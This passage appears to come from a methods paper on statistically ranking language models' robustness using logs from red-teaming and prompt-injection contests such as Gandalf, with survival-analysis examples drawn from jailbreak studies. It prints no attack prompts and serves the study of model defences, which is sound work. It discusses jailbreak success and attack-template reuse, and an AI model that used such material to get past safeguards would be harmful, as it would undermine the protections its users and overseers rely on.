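Haldane's rule also shows how much data a ranking needs. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) reports that the mean squared error of the corrected estimate, as a fraction of p², stays below 1/(k − 2) for any p when k is at least 3. Stopping at 102 breaks therefore keeps the typical error below a tenth of p. That takes about 1,200 attempts on a model with a chance of 8.5% and about 20,400 on one with a chance of 0.5%. A contest with the same number of attempts on every model would thus have the largest errors, relative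 to p, for the most robust models. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, refers to confidence intervals designed for this way of sampling, including intervals for the ratio of two probabilities, which a comparison of two models needs.

### When attackers differ in skill

When attackers differ in skill, the pooled rate no longer equals their average chance of a break per attempt. Suppose half of them have a 50% chance on each attempt, the other half have a 5% chance, and everyone continues until their first break. A skilled attacker needs 2 attempts on average and an unskilled one needs 20. One of each therefore adds 2 breaks and an average of 22 attempts, so the pooled rate is 9.1%, although the average attacker's chance is 27.5%. The pooled rate is lower because the unskilled attackers, who take longer to succeed, make 91% of the attempts.

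Averaging each attacker's success rate instead gives 42.5%, which is too high. The share of attackers who succeed on their first attempt does come out at 27.5%, but this measure uses only one log row per attacker, and a first attempt may poorly predict what people can do after practice.

The 9.1% correctly measures the share of attempts in such a contest that succeed. But ranking models by this share can put them in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know how well they resist skilled attackers, as two more invented models show.

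| Model | Chance for skilled attackers | Chance for unskilled attackers | Average chance | Pooled rate if everyone stops at the first break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 25% | 5% | 15% | 8.3% |
| Hazel | 50% | 2.5% | 26.3% | 4.8% |

Skilled attackers break Hazel twice as easily as Fir, and the average attacker also has a better chance against Hazel, but the pooled rate makes Hazel look nearly twice as robust. Skilled attackers barely affect that rate because they need only two or four attempts, while unskilled attackers need 20 or 40. When people leave once they have broken a model, the pooled rate mainly measures how well the model resists its weaker attackers. The scoring of the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge encouraged people to leave at that point.

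### Giving up

Attackers also leave without a break. In the mixed crowd, where half have a 50% chance and half 5%, the pooled rate depends heavily on how long people persist:

| Attempts before giving up | Pooled rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% |
| 3 | 22.1% |
| 10 | 14.0% |
| No limit | 9.1% |

The model and the crowd are the same in every row. Skilled attackers succeed and leave early, so later attempts come mostly from unskilled people. The crowd's success rate therefore falls even though each person's chance of success stays the same. A model that attracts persistent attackers can look three times as robust as an identical model whose attackers leave after one try.

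On the 2025 leaderboard, the models with the lowest success rates also tended to receive the most attempts. If the extra attempts came largely from less skilled people who kept trying, those attempts lowered the models' rates further and exaggerated the gaps in the ranking. An analyst with the full log could check this by recalculating each model's rate from only each person's first two or three attempts at each scenario.

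A more serious error is to leave attackers who gave up out of the average number of attempts. Suppose again that all attackers have the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and that they give up after ten failures. With p = 10%, 65% of attackers succeed, after 4.6 attempts on average. With p = 1%, only 9.6% succeed, after 5.4 attempts on average. The second model is ten times as hard to break, but this average makes it look only 17% harder. The average can't rise above 5.5 however small p becomes, because a very rare success is about equally likely to come on any of the ten attempts.

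Including the attempts of attackers who gave up corrects the estimate in this simple case. Of 1,000 attackers with a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 96 succeed after a combined total of some 520 attempts, and the other 904 give up after a combined total of 9,040. Dividing all 9,560 attempts by the 96 breaks gives the true figure of about 100 attempts per break.

### Attacks per exploit

A published measure has this flaw. Gandalf is an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, with stronger defences at each level. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, analysed 279,675 prompts from a version that gave players different models and defences at random. The researchers work at Lakera, the security company behind the game. Their main measure is the *attacker failure rate*, the share of sessions that end without success, where a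 session is one player's attempts at one level. For settings where the number of attempts matters too, they propose *attacks per exploit*, "the expected number of attacks submitted by a successful attacker". They estimate it as

Σ Nᵢ(1 − Bᵢ) / Σ (1 − Bᵢ).

Here Nᵢ is the number of attacks in session i, and Bᵢ is 1 if they all failed and 0 if the player succeeded. The factor (1 − Bᵢ) removes every attack by an unsuccessful player. But the paper describes the formula in words as the total number of attacks divided by the total number of successful exploits, which would include those attacks. If one player succeeds after 3 attacks and another gives up after 40, the formula gives 3 and the verbal description gives 43.

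The difference is clear in the results for the strongest defence, which combines a detailed system prompt with filters. Pfister and colleagues tested this defence on three models in three applications.

| Application | Model | Attackers who failed | Attacks per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 42.1 |
| General assistant | GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined |
| General assistant | GPT-4 | 78% | 86.6 |
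| Summarising texts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 43.4 |
| Summarising texts | GPT-4o mini | 83% | 2.0 |
| Summarising texts | GPT-4 | 75% | 35.0 |
| Talking about wizards | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 48.2 |
| Talking about wizards | GPT-4o mini | 80% | 62.3 |
| Talking about wizards | GPT-4 | 88% | 14.7 |

In all three applications, the model that defeated the largest share of attackers has either the lowest number of attacks per exploit or no figure for it. The 2.0 for GPT-4o mini can only have come from the formula. If 83% of players failed, there were about five failures for every success, so even one attack per player would make about six attacks per exploit. If the players who failed had made 20 attacks each, the verbal version would have given 102.

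Few players got as far as this defence, so chance probably explains some of the reversals, and the 2.0 may rest on a single success. The measure accurately shows how long successful players took, but not how hard a defence is to beat. A defence that drives away everyone except a few quick winners gets a bad score, and a defence that nobody beats gets no score.

The attacker failure rate includes every attacker, but it depends on how many attempts they make before quitting. A survival curve shows the share of attackers who have not yet broken the model as effort increases, so evaluators don't have to choose a single cut-off.

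Giving up also changes who is left to attack the next target. When GPT-4o mini was restricted to talking about wizards, 73% of players failed at Gandalf's second level. Another level kept the same instructions and added a filter, which can't have made the password easier to extract, yet only 41% failed there. Players could reach that level only by beating the second, so the weakest had already dropped out and the rest had practised. Pfister and colleagues recognise this selection and compare models on such later levels only by how much security each defence adds to the second level.

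### Reusing one discovery

Repeating an attack that works also distorts the counts. Two identical models might each have 10 breaks in 1,000 attempts when one participant finds an attack that succeeds half the time on both. She uses it 60 times on the first model, for 30 more breaks, and 4 times on the second, for 2 more. The success rates are now 3.8% and 1.2%, a threefold gap that exists only because she used the attack more often on the first model.

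Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the 2026 prompt injection competition data. They computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each attack and dropped attacks with matching hashes on the same model and scenario. An extra space changes the hash, so lightly edited copies stayed in the data. The same text also counted separately for each model and scenario. That is reasonable, since each model is a new test, but it means one discovery can add many breaks.

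To find lightly edited copies, the organisers converted successful attacks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and linked those that were very similar. They looked for families of attacks that had worked on at least three scenarios, and found five:

| Scenarios broken | Models broken | Attacks in the family | Participants who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
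| 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Four different people supplied the four families that covered the most scenarios. The five families contain only 117 attacks, compared with the competition's 8,648 breaks, but the true extent of reuse could be considerably larger. The organisers appear to have searched their benchmark, a sample of 2,679 successful attacks with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. That limit removes much of the repetition, and the three-scenario rule leaves out templates that someone reused within a single scenario.

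Reusing attacks can distort the results most for robust models, because they have so few breaks. The published rates imply about 60 breaks for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1,670 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A template that added 20 breaks to each would raise the count for Opus by a third and the count for Gemini by about 1%.

Of the 279,675 prompts in Gandalf's data, 246,401 were distinct, so about 12% repeated a text already in the data. Only about half of those repeats went to the same model, application and level. An exact filter like the one in the 2026 competition would have removed that half but kept the others, which reused a text against a different target.

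Removing every copy would also skew the count. Models can respond differently to the same text each time, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Repeats therefore help show how reliably an attack works, and anyone who deletes them has to decide whether to keep the failure or the success. Real attackers also share templates, so a model that falls to a reusable template has a real weakness, but the number of breaks from that template also depends on how often people chose to use it. In their analysis of attack strategies, Dziemian and colleagues note that some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy. They saw no clearly right way to remove such duplicates and left the data unchanged.

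Publishing several counts would be more informative than choosing one filter. For each model, an organiser could report the number of breaks, the number of distinct families of attacks behind them and the number of people who achieved at least one. Readers could then tell whether thirty breaks came from one template or from thirty unrelated ideas.

### Attempts by one person are not independent

Even when repetition doesn't bias a success rate, it makes the rate less certain than it appears. The usual confidence interval for a percentage assumes that every attempt is an independent trial. But attempts by the same person share that person's skill and favourite templates, so a thousand attempts by one participant tell us less about a model than one attempt each by a thousand participants. Statisticians call such data *clustered*. If every attacker makes m attempts, clustering multiplies the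 variance of the success rate by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same attacker. It is 0 if attackers don't differ at all and 1 if each attacker either always succeeds or always fails. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. When attackers make different numbers of attempts, a good approximation replaces m with an average that weights each attacker by the number of attempts, so the heaviest users count most.

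Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for tool use, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would take about 90,000 independent attempts. The whole competition had 271,588 attempts across three settings, an average of about 90,500 per setting, so the interval allows for little or no clustering, and the paper describes no adjustment for it.

The effect could be large, because 50 people made about 88% of the attempts. For a rough calculation, assume that they made the same share in every setting, divided equally among them, and that ρ is only 0.01. For tool use, this would mean that attackers' true success rates typically differ from the average by about two percentage points, a modest spread for a crowd of experts and beginners. Working back from the widths of the published intervals to the number of attempts, the intervals would become:

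| Setting | Success rate | Published interval | Rough interval with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% | 4.3–5.4% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% | 2.7–3.6% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% | 2.1–2.9% |

Tool use still stands apart, but the intervals for computer use and coding now overlap. A larger ρ would widen all three further.

An analyst who has the full log does not need to guess ρ. They can draw 464 participants at random from the competition's 464, with repeats allowed, and include every attempt by each person drawn. Recalculating the ranking for thousands of such draws shows how much it depends on who happened to take part. This procedure, a *cluster bootstrap*, also handles comparisons between models correctly. When the same people attack two models, a strong participant raises both rates, so the difference between the models can be more certain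 than their separate intervals suggest.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when a few people dominate the data, because the result then depends on how often those people are drawn. It also helps to leave out the most active participants one at a time and check whether any models change places. Resampling people does not account for attack templates that spread between them, such as the family of attacks that came from nine participants.

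None of this removes bias. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish systematic mismeasurement from the sampling variation that confidence intervals describe. With enough attackers, a cluster bootstrap would put a narrow interval around Hazel's pooled rate of 4.8%, but Hazel would still rank above Fir even though skilled attackers break Hazel twice as easily as Fir.

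## Time to first break

A success rate mixes people who stopped after one try with people who stopped after forty. Analysts can separate them by recording how many attempts each attacker needed, but that number is unknown for attackers who never succeeded. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They handle it with *survival analysis*, a set of methods for studying the time until an event. In an attack log, the event is one attacker's first break of one model on one scenario.

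### From rows to durations

The analyst turns the log into one record for each combination of attacker, model and scenario. Each record counts the attacker's attempts on that combination, up to and including the first break, and ignores any later ones. Hours or money could be used instead of attempts. If the attacker stops without a break, the record is *censored* and marked with a plus sign. We then know that a break would have taken more attempts than the attacker made, but not how many more. In the ten-row log of attacks on Alder and Birch, Ana got a refund from Alder on her second attempt, so her record is 2. Ben tried three times to get a refund from Birch and failed, so his record is 3+. Cal got an address out of Birch on his third attempt, so that record is 3. He also sent one attempt to Alder in between, but it doesn't count toward his record for Birch.

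An attacker is *at risk* at attempt n if they made at least n attempts and had no break before the n-th. Ben is at risk at his third attempt but not at a fourth, because he made only three.

The choice of starting point can change a ranking. If the clock starts at each person's first attempt on a model added late, such as o3 in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the analyst compares veterans' first attempts on it with beginners' first attempts on other models. The clock could instead count all the attempts a person has made since joining the contest. An attacker who had already made 300 attempts would then enter o3's risk group at attempt 301, which statisticians call *delayed entry*, and be compared only with people of similar experience.

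The analyst must also define what counts as a break. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which describes a training method for models that handle images and text, plots survival curves over conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation fails at the first turn whose safety score is below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Because this threshold is a choice, the paper repeats the comparison at other thresholds, and the trained model stays ahead of the untrained one. A contest analyst could similarly repeat the comparison with a stricter and a more lenient judge.

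### A Kaplan–Meier curve by hand

Suppose five people attack model A and five others attack model B, all on the same scenario:

- Model A: 2, 4, 5+, 8, 10+
- Model B: 1, 3+, 3+, 3+, 6

After three attempts, one of five attackers had broken A and one of five had broken B. Three of B's attackers then left, so B's lower final count, two breaks to A's three, may reflect less effort by its attackers rather than greater robustness.

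The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* uses every attacker for as long as he or she stayed. At each attempt k at which somebody succeeds, the analyst divides the number of breaks, dₖ, by the number of attackers at risk, rₖ. The remainder, 1 − dₖ/rₖ, is the share who got past that attempt without a break. Multiplying these shares gives the survival curve:

Ŝ(n) = Π (1 − dₖ/rₖ), taken over all k up to n.

| Model | Attempt | At risk | Breaks | Share without a break | Curve after this attempt |
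|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

At six attempts the curve is 0.60 for A and 0 for B, which reverses the ranking by raw shares. The attacker who stopped working on A after five attempts is counted in the first two rows but not in the third, where only two attackers remain.

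B's curve ends at zero because the method transfers the weight of attackers who quit to those still trying. Each of B's five attackers starts with a fifth of the weight. After three of them quit, the one person still trying represents 80% of all attackers, so her break at attempt six drops the curve from 0.80 to zero. If she had failed on that attempt and then quit, the curve would have stayed at 0.80, well above A's.

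Five attackers therefore prove very little. The usual measure of uncertainty is Greenwood's formula,

Var Ŝ(n) = Ŝ(n)² · Σ dₖ / (rₖ(rₖ − dₖ)).

For A at six attempts, the variance is 0.36 × (1/20 + 1/12) = 0.048, so the standard error is 0.22. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an upper limit above 1, so analysts usually calculate the interval for ln(−ln Ŝ) and convert it back. The resulting interval is 0.13 to 0.88. For B, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no interval.

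The *log-rank test* compares two whole curves. At every attempt with a break, the analyst calculates how many breaks to expect on B if the two models were equally hard to break. At attempt 1, half of those at risk are attacking B, so B's expected share is 0.5. It is 4/9 at attempt 2, 1/5 at attempt 4, 1/3 at attempt 6, and 0 at attempt 8, when nobody is left attacking B. These add up to 1.48 expected breaks on B, compared with 2 actual breaks. The p-value is about 0.58, so two equally robust models would show a gap at least this large more than half the time.

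### Hazards and hazard ratios

Kaplan–Meier curves don't take account of differences in scenario or experience. Regression models can, and they work with the *hazard*, the chance of a first break at attempt n for someone who has had none so far. If h(n) is the hazard, the survival curve is the product of (1 − h(k)) over all attempts up to n. A *discrete hazard model* sets

ln[h(n) / (1 − h(n))] = αₙ + βx,

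where x is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. The terms αₙ let the hazard rise or fall from one attempt to the next, and β is the difference between the models. This is ordinary logistic regression with one row per attempt, which is how an attack log is already laid out. Analysts only have to delete the rows after each first break, and they can add terms for the scenario or the attacker's experience.

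If αₙ is the same at every attempt, the fitted hazard is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts, which is 3/29 (10.3%) for A and 2/16 (12.5%) for B. The pooled success rate, counted up to the first break, is therefore the estimate from a survival model that assumes a constant hazard.

The *Cox model* is the most common alternative:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(βx).

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for model A, which may have any shape, and exp(β) is the *hazard ratio*. Estimating β does not require estimating h₀, only knowing which attackers were at risk at each break and which of them succeeded. For the ten invented attackers, the hazard ratio of B to A is about 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 13.

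A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at every level of effort, attackers with no break so far are twice as likely to break B as A with their next unit of effort. This doesn't mean that twice as many attackers succeed on B. Under the Cox model, B's survival curve is A's raised to the power of the hazard ratio. With a ratio of 2, if 80% of attackers still have no break on A, 64% have none on B, and if 20% have none on A, 4% have none on B. In the second case, 80% of attackers have broken A and 96% have broken B, which is 1.2 times as many.

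Logistic regression instead gives an *odds ratio*, which is close to the hazard ratio when breaks are rare. Doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% gives an odds ratio of 2.02, but doubling it from 30% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 3.5.

Comparisons across a mixed set of scenarios need *stratification*. The analyst gives each scenario s its own baseline, h₀ₛ(t), and keeps one β for all of them. Each successful attacker is then compared only with others who were at risk on the same scenario, so a model doesn't look weak because people tried it mostly on easy scenarios. This assumes that the hazard ratio is the same in every scenario. Cedar, the invented model with a 50% chance of a break on one scenario and none on the other nine, has 25 times Elm's hazard on the first and zero hazard on the rest, so a single ratio estimated across all ten would not describe any of them.

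Attack data are often misread because fewer targets are left to break after each step. First successes therefore become rarer even when the hazard is constant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) finds that automated attacks that refine a prompt step by step mostly succeed in the first few steps, and concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns. That may well be right, but checking it requires the hazard at each step, which is the number of first successes divided by the number of targets still unbroken before that step. Even a falling hazard may only reflect who is left, as in the mixed crowd of skilled and unskilled attackers. Such unobserved differences are called *frailty*.

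### When the curves cross

Under the Cox model, one of any two AI models has the higher hazard throughout, so their survival curves can never cross. The estimated curves for A and B, however, do cross. A's estimated survival is higher after one attempt (1.00 against 0.80), B's is higher after four and five (0.80 against 0.60), and A's is higher again from the sixth.

The *restricted mean survival time* avoids the Cox assumption. It is the average number of attempts up to the first break, with anyone who lasts longer than a chosen limit τ counted as τ. Analysts get it by adding up the survival curve:

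RMST(τ) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1).

With a limit of six attempts, the restricted mean is 4.8 for A and 5.0 for B, so B ranks as slightly more robust. With a limit of ten, it is 6.6 for A and still 5.0 for B, so the ranking reverses. The measure is easy to explain and always gives an answer, but when curves cross, the ranking can depend on the limit.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt on an invented model called Larch has a 20% chance of success and each later attempt has a 1% chance, perhaps because one well-known trick either works at once or not at all. Every attempt on another invented model, Maple, has a 3% chance. More attackers will have broken Larch than Maple through the tenth attempt, but from the eleventh on, more will have broken Maple. After 50 attempts, 49% of attackers still haven't broken Larch, compared with 22% for Maple.

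A Cox model fitted to these two would still return a single hazard ratio, but its value would depend on how long attackers keep trying. If equally many people attack each model and all of them stop after three attempts, the hazard ratio of Larch to Maple is about 2.7. If all of them continue to 50 attempts, it is about 0.55, which reverses the ranking even though the models are the same. The log-rank test can miss such a difference altogether, because Larch's early breaks and Maple's later ones cancel out.

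Two models whose curves cross have no single ranking. An organiser can publish the curves and give the order at a few budgets, or choose one budget that suits the threat in question. The organiser should make this choice before anyone sees the results, because a developer could usually find a budget that favours its own model.

### Why people leave

The Kaplan–Meier and Cox methods both assume that people who leave at a given time had the same prospects as comparable people who carried on. This assumption, called *non-informative censoring*, is doubtful in a competition.

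Suppose 100 people attack one model. Fifty have a 30% chance of breaking it on each attempt. The other fifty have no chance and give up after three failures. If everyone had kept going, 51% would still have no break after ten attempts. The Kaplan–Meier curve instead falls to 6%, because only skilled attackers remain after the third attempt and the method assumes that those who left would have succeeded at the same rate. If the weaker attackers on an identical model persisted for ten attempts, its curve would correctly show 51%.

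The curve can also err in the opposite direction. If strong attackers leave a difficult model early to collect easier prizes elsewhere, the remaining attackers are weaker than those who left, and the curve makes the model look more robust than it is.

Attackers' records end for several reasons, and some are more worrying than others.

- *The contest closes.* The calendar stops everybody, whatever their prospects, so this is the least harmful kind of censoring. It can still matter if late starters differ from early ones. A technical failure that takes a model offline, as happened to SecAlign 70B in the 2026 prompt injection competition, is similar.
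- *The attacker quits the contest.* This may reflect a new job or a string of failures, and the log looks the same in both cases.
- *The attacker switches to another model.* People often switch because the other target seems easier, which makes this the most suspicious case. They also go on learning while they are away. Someone who returns after 40 attempts elsewhere makes a fourth attempt on the original model that is hardly comparable with the fourth attempt of a person who never left.

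A log doesn't record an attacker leaving a model, so analysts must infer the reason from later rows. Rows on other models mean the attacker switched. An attacker with no later rows probably quit if the last attempt came a week before the deadline, and probably ran out of time if it came in the final hour. Analysts can then fit the curves twice, handling switchers differently each time. The first fit ends a switcher's record when they first leave the model, and the second continues it if they return and includes their experience on other models as a variable in the hazard model.

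Tests on the log can show that leaving was related to the prospect of success, but they can't prove that it was unrelated, because nobody observed the attempts that the leavers didn't make. An analyst can take everyone who failed three times on a model and compare the earlier results on other models of those who stopped and those who continued. If the stayers had broken 25% of their other targets and the leavers 5%, the assumption that leaving was unrelated to the prospect of success has failed. A discrete hazard model with leaving as its event can test many variables at once, such as past success, the time of day or a recent break on another model. A variable that predicts leaving biases the results only if it also predicts breaks. When the log records that variable, analysts can compare attackers who share the same value of it or give extra weight to stayers who resemble the leavers.

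Attackers who stopped and later resumed would provide more direct evidence. The roughly 21,600 attempts made after the 2025 challenge officially closed could show how attackers interrupted by the deadline fared when they continued, although they no longer had prizes to win. An organiser could get better evidence by randomly selecting some attackers who quit and paying them to make ten more attempts.

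### How wrong the curve could be

Without such evidence, analysts can still work out the range of possible values. Suppose N people attack a model. Within a given budget, D of them break it and Q leave early without breaking it. The share who would not have broken the model within the budget is (N − D)/N if none of those who left would have succeeded, and (N − D − Q)/N if all of them would have. The true share for this group lies between these *worst-case bounds*, whatever the reasons for leaving.

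At six attempts, one person had left A early, which gives bounds of 0.40 and 0.60. Three people had left B, which gives bounds of 0 and 0.60. The Kaplan–Meier estimates are 0.60 for A, its upper bound, and 0 for B, its lower bound. B could be the more robust model for these ten people if the person who left A was about to succeed and those who left B were not. Up to three attempts, nobody had left early, so the value for both models is exactly 0.80.

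The gap between the bounds is Q/N, the share of attackers who left before reaching the budget, and in an open contest it will often be very large. The average participant outside the top 50 of the 2026 competition made about 80 attempts in all, enough to reach 20 attempts on at most four of the nearly five hundred combinations of model and scenario. Bounds at a budget of 20 would be almost uninformative about most participants because the log contains so little data at that budget.

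To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume something about the people who left, such as that their hazard would have been γ times that of the people who stayed, and then vary γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, γ = 0 gives the upper bound on survival, and a very large γ gives the lower bound. Suppose 200 people attack a model and 40 break it within five attempts. Another 100 then leave without breaking it, and half of the remaining 60 break it by attempt 20.

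| Assumption about the 100 leavers | Share without a break after 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| None would have succeeded | 0.65 |
| Half the hazard of the stayers | 0.50 |
| Same hazard (Kaplan–Meier) | 0.40 |
| Twice the hazard | 0.28 |
| All would have succeeded | 0.15 |

If nobody left a second model early and its curve stands at 0.55, the worst-case bounds don't settle which model is more robust. But the second model ranks as more robust as long as the hazard for the first model's leavers was at least half that for its stayers. Readers can use the comparison of leavers' and stayers' earlier results to judge whether that is plausible.

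### Studies with scripted attackers

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to language models, so far mostly with automated attackers. The study closest to a competition, *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI agents would help with harmful tasks over several turns of conversation. An automated attacker had up to ten strategies for each task, with at most ten turns per strategy, and stopped at its first success. Time was measured in strategies. The 176 prompts were 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set, each worded in four ways.

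Talokar and colleagues plot the Kaplan–Meier curve upside down, so that it shows the share of prompts jailbroken so far. They summarise it by adding up its values over the ten strategies. This sum equals the average score per prompt, where a prompt first jailbroken by the third strategy scores 8 and one never jailbroken scores 0, so a higher sum means a weaker model. Of the five models they tested in English, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to jailbreak, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was consistent across the numbers of strategies tried, so a single ranking is enough in this case.

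They also used a Cox model, stratified by task, to compare attacks in English with attacks in six other languages on three of the models. These are the 95% intervals for the hazard ratio relative to English, where values above 1 mean that the model is easier to jailbreak:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
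| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. The clearest result, for Qwen3-Next in Telugu, reflects poor tool use more than safety. Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that the agent often went along with the request but used its tools too badly for the outcome to count as a jailbreak. A low hazard can therefore mean that a model is incompetent at the forbidden task. The intervals on the discovery curves are probably too narrow, because the curves treat the 176 prompts as independent although the prompts come in groups of four about the same task.

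In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied a different event, the model's first wrong answer. They asked nine models questions from 39 academic subjects, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and sent up to eight scripted follow-ups that pressed the model to change its answer. The data covered 36,951 turns. Abrupt changes of content from one prompt to the next were associated with a much higher hazard of a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the Cox model estimated an increase by a factor of about 4.7, but the size of this effect changed over the conversation, which violates the Cox assumption of a constant hazard ratio. Log-rank tests clearly separated the conversations that the survival models had classed as high and low risk (p < 0.001).

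Li and colleagues prefer *accelerated failure time* models, in which a variable stretches or shrinks the time to the event instead of multiplying the hazard, as it does in a Cox model. They compared the two using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome, where lower is better. The Cox models scored about 0.34 over the eight rounds and the accelerated models about 0.18. The size of this difference is somewhat suspicious, because the Cox models did worse than a forecast of 50% for every conversation, which would score 0.25, and one of the accelerated models had a perfect 0.000 in the last round. Something in the calculation may have favoured one kind of model. The violation of the Cox assumption doesn't depend on these scores.

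The largest of these studies, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), had no attacker. Agents from eight model families could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one at the end, as in the marshmallow test. In about 82% of the 84,540 runs, the agent never took the small reward, and in 6% it took it at the first step. In a discrete hazard model, the odds of giving in at a given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent told to be a child as for one told to be an adult. The hazard curves of different models differed enough in shape that they could easily cross. Some were nearly flat, others had an early spike, and those of Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small rose both early and late.

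The same study shows why a restricted mean is worth checking by hand. If 82% of runs last all 20 steps, the mean must be at least about 16.5 steps, even if every other run ends at once. Bogdanov and colleagues report a mean of 16.47, about that minimum, but also a median of about 17 steps among the runs that ended early. The two figures can't both be true with a limit of 20 steps, so the limit or the averaging must have differed from the description.

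In all these studies, the attackers are programs that run until they break the target or use up a fixed budget. The Kaplan–Meier curve therefore equals the share of targets still unbroken after each step, and the method's adjustment for attackers who quit early is never used. The studies show how to calculate the curves, but they offer no evidence on how reliable the curves are when people choose when to stop.

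### Human intruders

Experiments with human attackers are much older. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, reported a pilot in which they let computer engineering students attack a network of 22 university workstations that other people were using. They wanted a measure of security like those engineers use for reliability, and proposed the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort without a breach. This probability plotted against effort is a survival curve. They used effort instead of elapsed time because hours in which nobody attacks a system provide no evidence of its resistance.

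In later work from this programme, again with students as the attackers, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, divided an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly luck. In the standard phase, attackers use methods they know, and breaches are considerably more likely. The chance drops again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to invent something new. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, found that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution. That distribution has a constant hazard, so an attacker who has spent ten hours without success is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started.

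This gives some support for treating a practised attacker's attempts as having a constant chance of success, at least for a while. But it concerns the time between breaches. The time to the first breach includes the learning phase, so its hazard should start low and rise. If a model in a competition attracted mainly newcomers, many of them would still be learning when they attacked it, and the model would look robust as a result.

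Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested the exponential assumption on intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted poorly. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better, and a Pareto distribution was the better fit for the time to the first intrusion. Under a Pareto distribution, the hazard keeps falling, and a few systems last a very long time without an intrusion.

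The exponential and Pareto distributions can agree over the observed range and diverge beyond it. If half of all systems are broken within 10 hours, 0.4% remain unbroken after 80 hours under an exponential curve and 11% under a simple Pareto curve. The power law that Feng and colleagues derived for repeated jailbreak attempts has the same long tail as the Pareto curve. If an analyst uses data on ten attempts per person to estimate what a thousand would achieve, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of distribution.

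Holm's result doesn't directly contradict the students' experiments. He measured calendar time, which includes the idle hours that Olovsson and colleagues wanted to leave out, and he pooled data from many different machines and intruders. Even if each machine had its own constant hazard, the hazard across the pooled data would fall.

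## Measuring effort in attempts, hours, money and computation

A survival curve needs a unit of effort on its horizontal axis. Attempts are the usual choice, but one attempt may be a template pasted in five seconds and another the result of a weekend's work. Two models can swap ranks when an analyst measures effort in hours or dollars instead.

Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by their *work factor*, the amount of computation an adversary needs to break them. Littlewood and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for a similar measure for whole computer systems. Like Olovsson and colleagues in the same year, they adapted methods from reliability engineering, replacing hours of operation with attackers' effort. They considered the idea tentative, partly because nobody knew how to combine an attacker's time, money and skill into one number.

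Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005) applied a similar idea to software flaws in *Quantitative Vulnerability Assessment of Systems Software*. More people search for flaws in a popular operating system, so a count of known flaws partly measures popularity. They therefore estimated the effort E from the number of people using the system in each period, added up over time, and modelled the flaws found so far as

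y = B(1 − e^(−λE)),

where B is the number of flaws that will eventually come to light and λ is the rate of discovery. Two systems with the same B and λ can have very different counts if one has ten times as many users. The share of scenarios ever broken in a competition has the same weakness.

### Breaks per unit of effort

The simplest way to allow for unequal effort is to divide the number of breaks, B, by the effort, E. If breaks occur independently at a constant rate λ per unit of effort, their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. The exact 95% interval for λ runs from

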